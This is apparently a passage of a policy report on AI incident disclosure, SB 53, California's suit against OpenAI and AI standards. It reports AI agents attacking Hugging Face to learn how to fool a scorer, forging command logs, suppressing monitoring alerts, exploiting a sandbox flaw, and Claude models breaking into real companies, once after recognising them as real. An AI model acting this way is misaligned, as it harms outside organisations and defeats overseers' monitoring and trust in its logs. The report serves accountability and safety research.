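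METR and OpenAI give different accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said in July that they were looking for the test's solutions in Hugging Face's database, and its August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. News coverage, such as Fortune (2026), had given the same explanation. But according to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task within hours of finding one another. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check.

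Preventing another attack depends on the purpose of this one. If the agents were trying to get the solutions, OpenAI could make a repeat less likely by storing them more securely. If they were trying to fool the scorer, similar behaviour might occur in any test with an automatic scorer. OpenAI reports elsewhere in its document that the models tried to trick the scorer, so the disagreement is about the purpose of the attack, not whether the agents tried to deceive anything.

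The accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether the logs were accurate. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of the agents' actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, an agent had at some point made it look as if one command had run when another had. These were all small experiments, and METR found no sign of anything more ambitious, though a successful forgery might have left no sign. The two organisations may have been describing different logs, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document resolves this.

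METR's investigation can't confirm OpenAI's account of the missed alerts, because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its internal investigation. The scope also excluded the earlier events in training. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and chose which dates METR could examine.

The choice of transcripts also affected the findings. On its first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in this selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. METR revised its report significantly as a result.

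Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, too much for three people to read in six days. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack and powered roughly 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but can't rule them out, and thinks Sol may have described the other agents too charitably.

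According to The Decoder, METR has proposed a fuller investigation that would also examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had taught them to behave this way. METR expects that this could take weeks or months.

### The breaches that Anthropic found in its old tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to search its past cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

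In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company and find a hidden piece of text. Its instructions described everything as a simulation without internet access, but Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

Three models were involved, and they behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs, the model's reasoning eventually acknowledged that the system was real, but it carried on.
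- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. The model had considered that it might be on the real internet, and then reasoned its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

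Anthropic argues that these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude did not break out of anything and had false information about where it was. The argument is convincing for the internal model but weaker for Opus 4.7, which continued after it had recognised the real system. Anthropic replies that in two of the four runs the model decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Readers of the post could not check this because Anthropic withheld the transcripts to protect the affected organisations. It promised to release a lightly redacted transcript about the malicious package, and said it was discussing a review in which METR would have access to all of the transcripts.

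Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing and might never have known without Anthropic's review. Anthropic deserves some credit for looking. But the earliest incidents date from April, so the evidence had been in its transcripts for about three months, and Anthropic began the review because a competitor had published an incident report.

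The time a developer takes to notify a victim is one of the easier parts of an incident report to check, because the victim knows when the message arrived. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and notified the organisations the following Monday. OpenAI learned in August of the access to the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government in September.

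### What an incident reveals about causes and frequency

One well-documented incident, like a single success in a test, is enough to show that a failure is possible. Since July 2026, OpenAI can no longer argue that the test environment it was using then would hold if a model tried to leave it.

Incident records can also be good evidence of what caused an incident. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. This is strong evidence that agents turned to forbidden methods when they had tasks they had little hope of solving and plenty of time to reason.

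OpenAI goes further and calls the incident an outlier that came from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". But impossible tasks and models that keep trying anyway are unlikely to be rare in AI research, and OpenAI's own findings also give some reason to doubt its claim. In May, an agent with a spreadsheet task couldn't open the files it needed, and it too tried to get onto the internet through the shared software. OpenAI also looked back at one of the training runs behind the main model and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during the run.

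A failure rate is much harder to get from an incident. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but that rate is for cybersecurity tests in which the model could have reached the internet and had none of the usual product safeguards. Readers can infer little from it about how Claude behaves when a customer asks it to tidy up a spreadsheet.

The participation rate in the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents are counted. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. But among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. The agents also recruited one another, so their decisions were far from independent, and neither percentage would reliably predict participation in a test without a message board.

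### Incidents that nobody records

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. An AI program wrote the summary, and a notice on the page warns against reporting the contents as the OECD's official view. Such monitors make incidents easier to find and compare, but they can include only what somebody has noticed and disclosed. For example, a search in June would have found none of Anthropic's three breaches, although at least one had already happened.

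The number of recorded incidents depends on the detection rate, the share of incidents that somebody notices and writes down. If the detection rate is d and the record contains k incidents, a simple estimate of the true number is

N ≈ k/d

If each incident has a 50% chance of being detected, independently of the others, two recorded incidents suggest that about four took place. This estimate is very rough, because two recorded incidents are compatible with any true number from two to about ten.

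An empty record is even less informative. At a detection rate of d, the chance that nobody recorded any of N incidents is (1 − d)ᴺ. If d is 50%, a developer would have an empty record one time in eight with three incidents, or one time in sixteen with four. The table uses the same 5% convention as the rule of three.

| Detection rate | Estimated true number if two are on record | Largest true number still compatible with an empty record |
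|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 20 | 28 |

A developer with good monitoring can be safer than a careless competitor even if it has more incidents on record. Anthropic added three incidents to its record in two days because it started looking for them. A buyer who chose the developer with the fewest published incidents would reward developers that don't search their logs.

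Developers rarely know what share of incidents they detect. One way to estimate it is to stage harmless fake incidents and count how many the monitors catch. METR used a different method to check how complete its own data was. It drew 100 random messages from the board, looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them, and concluded that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity there. This method requires a separate list to sample from, like the board's messages, and nobody has such a list of all the incidents at an AI company.

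The calculation also assumes that each incident is found or missed independently, but one blind spot can hide many at once. The same misunderstanding about internet access led to all six of Anthropic's runs, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular was checking for it. Anthropic's search could also have missed other kinds of trouble, because it looked for runs in which Claude had reached the internet.

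### How incidents changed a risk rating

In its 1 September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Its reason, as in its August risk report, was the recent disclosures of incidents.

The change reflects Anthropic's reduced confidence in its own evidence, not a verdict on the new model. On Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, which had the more favourable rating. When Anthropic published the Mythos 5 card in June, at least one of the three breaches had already taken place. Anthropic had the transcripts but rated the risk as very low without knowing what was in them.

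Readers tracking the rating over time also have to watch for errors in the cards. The summary of the June card originally gave the alignment risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the detailed section. Someone who had saved the first version would have seen no change when the rating became "low" in September. Anthropic had already described the risk for the earlier Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", so in its view the risk was rising before the rating changed from "very low" to "low".

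None of these words is defined by a number. The incidents were serious enough to move the rating by one step, but outsiders can't tell whether they nearly moved it by two, or how a fourth incident would affect it.

Developers can also disclose incidents in a system card. In the September card, Anthropic discloses that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment for the test, to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and said it was reporting it for transparency. The card also mentions rare cases, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored internally, in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks. Few people outside Anthropic could have learned of the sandbox incident or these cases without the card.

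### What to publish and what to hold back

The best argument for publishing incident reports comes from the last ten days of July, when OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched its own tests as a result, and organisations learned of break-ins they had not noticed. If OpenAI had settled the matter privately with Hugging Face, Anthropic might have gone on running tests with an open internet connection.

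Defenders also learn from these reports. Hugging Face disclosed that the safety filters on leading commercial models blocked its attempts to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead, and advised others to have one ready before they need it, which a security team can do in an afternoon.

Publication also lets people hold a company to account. OpenAI's report discloses that staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Critics can cite that decision for years, and OpenAI will find it harder to treat the next such alert lightly.

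Developers have good reasons to leave some details out of incident reports. A precise description of an unfixed flaw would help attackers, so developers report flaws to the software's maker first and publish later, if at all. Victims have a claim to privacy, and so do the people whose details were in their databases. OpenAI refers to one affected company only as "Organization 1", and Anthropic does not name any of the three affected companies it reports on.

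Other reasons for withholding information serve the developer more than the public. METR reports that OpenAI limited the verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, to protect its intellectual property. Rival developers could learn from that material, but outsiders would also need it to judge whether training had caused the behaviour. Legal liability is another reason to withhold information, since a frank admission can become evidence in court. Any company's lawyers will point this out, and OpenAI's outside lawyers took part in its response to the attack.

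A developer can make redactions less damaging by letting an independent party describe them. METR states at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This gives readers a better idea of how much the missing passages matter. A developer can also publish material later. Anthropic said it would work on releasing more of its transcripts once it could do so without exposing the organisations concerned.

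Independent investigators who depend on a developer's permission may feel pressure to protect future access. METR admits that it considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this influenced some of its decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to see the records would have less reason to worry about this.

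## Product claims and disclosures required by law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and state attorneys general can legally demand company records that METR lacked, and can sue companies for misleading people. Most of the law they use is much older than AI and concerns product claims, which are statements a company makes to buyers or the public to promote a product. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies specifically to AI developers and requires the largest ones to publish some of the safety information they used to publish by choice.

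### How the FTC decides that a claim is deceptive

Federal law forbids deceptive business practices. In a policy statement of 1983, the FTC explained how it identifies one:

1. It looks for a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. A representation can be express, like "blocks 95% of attacks", or implied, like a picture of a padlock. An omission counts if the missing fact makes the rest misleading. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive, or that anyone actually fell for it.
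2. It asks how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand the claim. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group. The overall impression matters, so accurate fine print may not rescue a misleading headline.
3. It asks whether the claim is material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and also claims about health or safety.

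Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that reasonable buyers don't take it as fact, such as "the best coffee in the world". Nobody could test such a claim, and the FTC generally doesn't challenge it.

An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, a requirement called substantiation. A claim made without that basis can be deceptive even if nobody has proved it false. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting better evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that writes "tests show" must have tests that support the claim.

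The FTC applied these rules to an AI product in its case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, the detector was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing, which is close to chance. The FTC also alleged that Workado had trained the model only on academic writing while telling customers it had used a wider range of material. In August 2025 the FTC approved a final order that bars Workado from making claims about how well its products work without competent and reliable evidence. Workado settled, so no court examined the FTC's evidence.

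The Workado case is useful for reading system cards because the dispute was largely about test conditions. Even if the program had been 98% accurate on academic papers, a customer checking blog posts would have needed to know its accuracy on blog posts.

### Three statements under the test

A developer might call a new model "our safest model yet" in a launch post. "Safe" might be vague enough to count as puffery, but "safest yet" compares the model with its predecessors. If the developer publishes safety tests for all of them, buyers have a reason to take the comparison literally, and the developer would probably need evidence for it. That evidence may be mixed. Opus 5.5, for example, set a record on Anthropic's behavioural audit but had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests as an agent. If Anthropic had called it the company's safest model, a buyer who wanted to run agents could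 have complained that the claim left out the most relevant result. Anthropic instead reported a record score on a particular test, which is much easier to defend.

The second statement is a refusal rate in a system card, such as Haiku 5.5's 84.3% on requests for forbidden work. Most people who read that far into a card will understand that the test leaves out the product's extra safeguards, so if Anthropic ran it as described, the figure is unlikely to mislead them. The same number would be riskier on a sales page, in a claim such as "refuses 84.3% of harmful requests". Shoppers would take this as a claim about the product and about harmful requests in general, and a test with 61 requests and no product safeguards can't substantiate either.

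The third is an ISO/IEC 42001 badge on a sales page. The badge is literally accurate if the certificate is current and covers the company's management system. But a hospital buyer who sees it directly beneath a model's name, next to the words "safe for clinical use", may reasonably think that an outside body tested the model. This implied claim would be false and almost certainly material to a hospital. The developer could avoid the problem by moving the badge to a page about the company and adding a plain sentence on what the certifier examined.

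A developer might argue that its system card is a research report, which the US constitution protects more strongly than an advertisement. California's courts dealt with a similar argument in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which a customer sued Nike over press releases and letters defending working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The state's supreme court held that laws against false advertising could apply because Nike had made factual statements about its own business to potential customers. Nike later settled, and no court decided whether the statements were false. The California court's reasoning could extend to a system card that a launch post invites customers to read, although many of the card's readers will never buy anything.

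### From a voluntary report to a legal duty

SB 53 was the second attempt at AI legislation by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. His first bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

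Most of the duties in California's SB 53 concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. To meet the definition, the incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

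The law applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun to train a frontier model. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
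|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it, and review it every year |
| Transparency report for a new model | Basic facts, such as release date, intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators |
| Risk from internal use | None | Send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
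| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | The same |
| False or misleading statements | Forbidden about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it | Also forbidden about how it follows its framework |
| Civil penalty under the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

#### The framework

A large developer must describe how it sets and checks thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. Other required topics include outside assessment, protection of model weights from theft, incident response, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The developer must also describe how it takes national and international standards into account.

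SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to each topic but lets them choose the approach. It sets no threshold that every company must use. A company may change its framework, including by weakening a promise, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any important change.

Once a developer publishes the framework that SB 53 requires, it can be penalized for breaking it, so developers have a reason to be careful about what they promise there. OpenAI, for example, has two frameworks. If a court decided that only the *Frontier Governance Framework* was the one SB 53 requires, OpenAI could break a promise in its Preparedness Framework without risking this penalty. It still could not lawfully make misleading statements about the Preparedness Framework.

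#### The transparency report and the system card

A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Under this law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, so a release to a few approved customers counts. Giving a copy to an outside tester mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

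SB 53 explicitly allows the developer to include the required information in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. A large developer's system card can therefore be a voluntary publication and also fulfil a legal duty. But only a small part of a typical card is compulsory, and the legal minimum would probably fit into a few pages. SB 53 requires only summaries of the risk assessments, and it does not require tests of hallucinations, health advice or performance across demographic groups.

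Disputes may arise over whether an update, such as OpenAI's August update to the GPT-5.6 models, needs a new report. That depends on whether the model has changed "substantially", and the developer describes in its own framework how it decides this.

#### Redactions, mistakes and penalties

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An attorney general who later suspects that the company hid something will know that a full copy should exist, though the stored copy is of little use to the public.

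The ban on false statements exempts those that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. For example, a developer might rate a biological risk as low because it believes its filters cover all traffic, then learn, as Anthropic did, that the filters had been missing from some conversations for months. The developer may have believed the rating, but it is harder to judge whether it was reasonable to publish it without checking that the filters were on. The FTC's test has no comparable exception, since a sincere advertiser can still mislead its customers.

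A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Late amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Several violations would cost more, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists both laws among state measures that require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Under the RAISE Act, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act also allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations and sets up an oversight office within the state's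 financial regulator.

### Why SB 53 did not reach the July attacks

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, and that Wiener called the choice of the narrower law a mistake.

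The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury. The agents took datasets, credentials and code, and nobody was hurt.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. An autonomous cyberattack is one of the listed dangers, but the known damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion.
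- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. OpenAI did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

The fourth is the only one that leaves much room for argument. ExploitGym tested skill at attacking software, so it was arguably not designed to provoke deception. METR also found that some agents had made it look as if they had run different commands. But METR thought the agents were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the state would have to show that their deception of OpenAI demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, a standard that is open to interpretation.

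According to the committee's analysis, late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. This keeps officials from receiving too many reports of minor faults, but a near miss may go unreported until a similar failure injures someone.

If the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after it linked its agents to the break-in. The company told the public on 21 July, so the law would not have produced an earlier warning. The public would not have seen the report either, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised and combined information.

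OpenAI has since asked California for a stricter law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. This wording closely matches the Hugging Face attack and sets no minimum number of deaths. Engadget calls the proposal a surprising reversal because OpenAI had previously opposed such regulation in California.

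### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that no other state had sued over the cyberattacks. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws rather than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers conditions that harm a whole community or a large number of people.

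#### What the state alleges

The state bases its deception claim on OpenAI's assurances about its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight, that it monitored its models robustly, and that its sandboxes were secure enough to keep the models from doing damage outside them. The state alleges that these statements misled customers and the public because OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The complaint's introduction summarises the assurances rather than quoting them.

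A court might treat a general promise of "robust" monitoring as puffery, but "this environment has no internet access" is a statement of fact that the state can check against the logs. The state must also address whether the statement was material to customers. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday is not obviously worse off because an experimental model attacked Hugging Face. A business that trusts OpenAI with its files has more reason to care how well the company controls its agents. After *Kasky v. Nike*, the state can at least argue that statements about a company's conduct may be advertising.

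The public nuisance claim avoids some of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on anyone believing OpenAI. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer on the internet. It also argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of testing unsafely, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

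Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's own disclosures, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two of them. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state also cites OpenAI's long record of warning about AI-powered cyberattacks as a sign that the company knew the danger.

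#### Reading the allegations against the record

The complaint presents one side's case, and no court has ruled on it. Some of its statements also need careful reading. The best-known is that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 break-ins. International Business Times UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as minor as an agent opening a website it was supposed to leave alone.

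According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. This could suggest that Hugging Face traced the agents to OpenAI. In OpenAI's published timeline, OpenAI made the connection itself after an alert from its own monitoring. OpenAI appears slow in both versions, but they differ on whether its monitoring eventually worked.

The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI has called it unprecedented and, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports, a "warning shot" for the world. An event can be both unprecedented and foreseeable, and OpenAI's own account of the alerts before the attack helps the state's case that it was foreseeable.

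#### OpenAI's answer and the dispute over records

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had worked extensively and transparently to understand and address its agents' misbehaviour, and cited its published reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying incidents. His response is a fair answer to the suggestion that OpenAI did nothing after July, but it does little to show whether the company's earlier assurances were accurate, which OpenAI will have to address in court.

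Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state as saying that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and will continue to. Outsiders can't assess this dispute without seeing both the subpoenas and OpenAI's responses, but a judge can examine them and order OpenAI to produce more.

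The state wants the court to order safer testing and to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty violations would come to $200,000 per defendant, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. If a court counted each communication to OpenAI's customers in this way, the total could be very large.

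Other states have sued over ChatGPT itself. In June, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. It accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. These allegations fit the ordinary deception test more easily than California's do, because the people OpenAI allegedly misled are the people who used the product.

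### Whether liability makes cards more truthful or more guarded

A developer's lawyer who reads California's complaint may well advise the company to publish less. The state uses OpenAI's warnings as evidence that the company knew about the danger, and its later disclosures as evidence that its controls were weak. A company that had published nothing about monitoring would have given the state less material. Precise statements are also the easiest to prove false, so the legally safest wording is often the least useful to readers.

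There are some inconclusive signs of such caution. OpenAI softened its statement about self-improvement on the day it released GPT-6.2, but companies also edit documents to correct mistakes. The GPT-6.2 card, however, still reports several unflattering results, even though it appeared one day after California sued. OpenAI had probably finished most of the card before the suit, so later cards will be a better test of the suit's effect.

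The strongest example of liability encouraging candour is Anthropic's share-sale filing. Anthropic announced the more important news, that its threshold for AI research had been met, in this filing rather than in the Mythos 5.2 card published the day before. The filing carries stricter liability than the card, because US securities law can make a company liable for important errors and omissions in such a filing even if it did not intend to deceive investors. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the timing, and the card concerned a single model.

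SB 53 requires large developers to publish certain summaries, so they can't avoid the risk of making a false statement by publishing nothing. Everything beyond that minimum is voluntary, though, and a careful company might leave out its most informative chapters to limit its legal risk. The good-faith exception reduces this risk for a developer that honestly reports a result that turns out to be wrong. But the exception applies only to SB 53's own ban on false statements, and California sued OpenAI under other laws.

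Aviation offers one way to get franker reports. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a NASA-run system, and those who do so promptly can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. SB 53 also keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risks out of public records, but it doesn't protect developers from penalties in return for reporting. Extending that protection to AI companies would be harder to defend, because a pilot is usually on the aircraft that their mistake endangers, while an AI test may harm strangers at another company.

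*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, defends the general approach of SB 53. It argues that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence. The law relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design and disclose their own precautions, and it gives public bodies a role in checking the companies' claims. The report calls the law a "critical first step" and recommends more capacity for evaluating models and better reporting of serious incidents. Some contributors have since taken jobs with interested parties, including a writer now at Anthropic, another now at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser now at OpenAI. These jobs don't make the argument wrong, but they are relevant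 when judging a recommendation to trust companies first.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the law against ten principles of its chosen framework, finds only partial or vague agreement with them, and asks whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk.

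The text of SB 53 largely supports the first objection. The law protects employees who report dangers or violations and lets officials review what developers send them, but it creates no routine inspections. Wiener's earlier bill had included outside audits. Bonta had to use subpoenas to check OpenAI's statements. About two months after announcing his investigation, he was still complaining in court that the company had not told him about every incident it knew of.

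## Industry standards for AI

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they take national and international standards into account, but it doesn't name any. A kettle maker could cite the international safety standard for kettles, whereas no recognised standards body has agreed how safe a frontier model has to be. Frontier developers can follow ISO/IEC 42001 in managing their AI work, and a European standard on a similar subject has existed since the summer of 2026.

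### What makes a document a standard

A recognised body, such as ISO or a national standards institute, adopts a standard by consensus among people with different interests. For companies to show that they meet the standard, it must also contain requirements that an outsider can check.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the European process for writing AI standards. The European Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, prepares a draft, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on it. The drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. An auditor who finds no test records can fail a company if the standard uses "shall" for keeping a record of each test, but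 the company could still conform if the word is "should".

Other groups can comment too. adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer body ANEC contributed from the beginning to the committee's first standard for the EU's AI Act.

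Outsiders may still find the process hard to follow. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, calls for more openness about how these standards are developed.

Like industry standards, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contain requirements, some of them easy to check. But each applies only to the company that wrote it, and that company can change it without anyone else's agreement. A system card is even less like a standard, because it mostly reports test results. METR has found many common elements in developers' safety policies, and these could help a committee write a first draft of a standard. The committee would then have to get competing companies, governments and consumer groups to accept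 one text.

### Four kinds of standard

Standards differ in what they regulate, and a restaurant kitchen illustrates the main kinds.

| Kind of standard | What it regulates | In a kitchen | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system | How an organisation sets policy, assigns responsibility and corrects mistakes | Managers review complaints every month | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Process | The steps of one activity | Cooks measure and record the temperature of each chicken | prEN 18228, a European draft on risk management |
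| Performance | The result | The chicken contains no salmonella | None for frontier models |
| Reporting | What to disclose | The menu lists allergens | STREAM, a proposal for chemical and biological tests |

A kitchen can meet one kind of standard and fail another. Its cooks may follow the procedure perfectly and still make customers ill if the managers set the cooking temperature too low.

Some standards only describe how to measure something. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, explains how to measure the performance of programs that sort things into classes, as the smile detector does. Two laboratories that follow it can compare their results, but it sets no minimum score.

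### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published this standard in December 2023. It applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

- Clause 4: the organisation works out who has an interest in its AI work and which activities its management system covers.
- Clause 5: senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
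- Clause 6: the organisation assesses risks, plans what to do about them and sets objectives.
- Clause 7: it provides money, competent staff and proper records.
- Clause 8: it carries out its plans.
- Clause 9: it monitors the results, audits itself and reports to management.
- Clause 10: it corrects failures and keeps improving the system.

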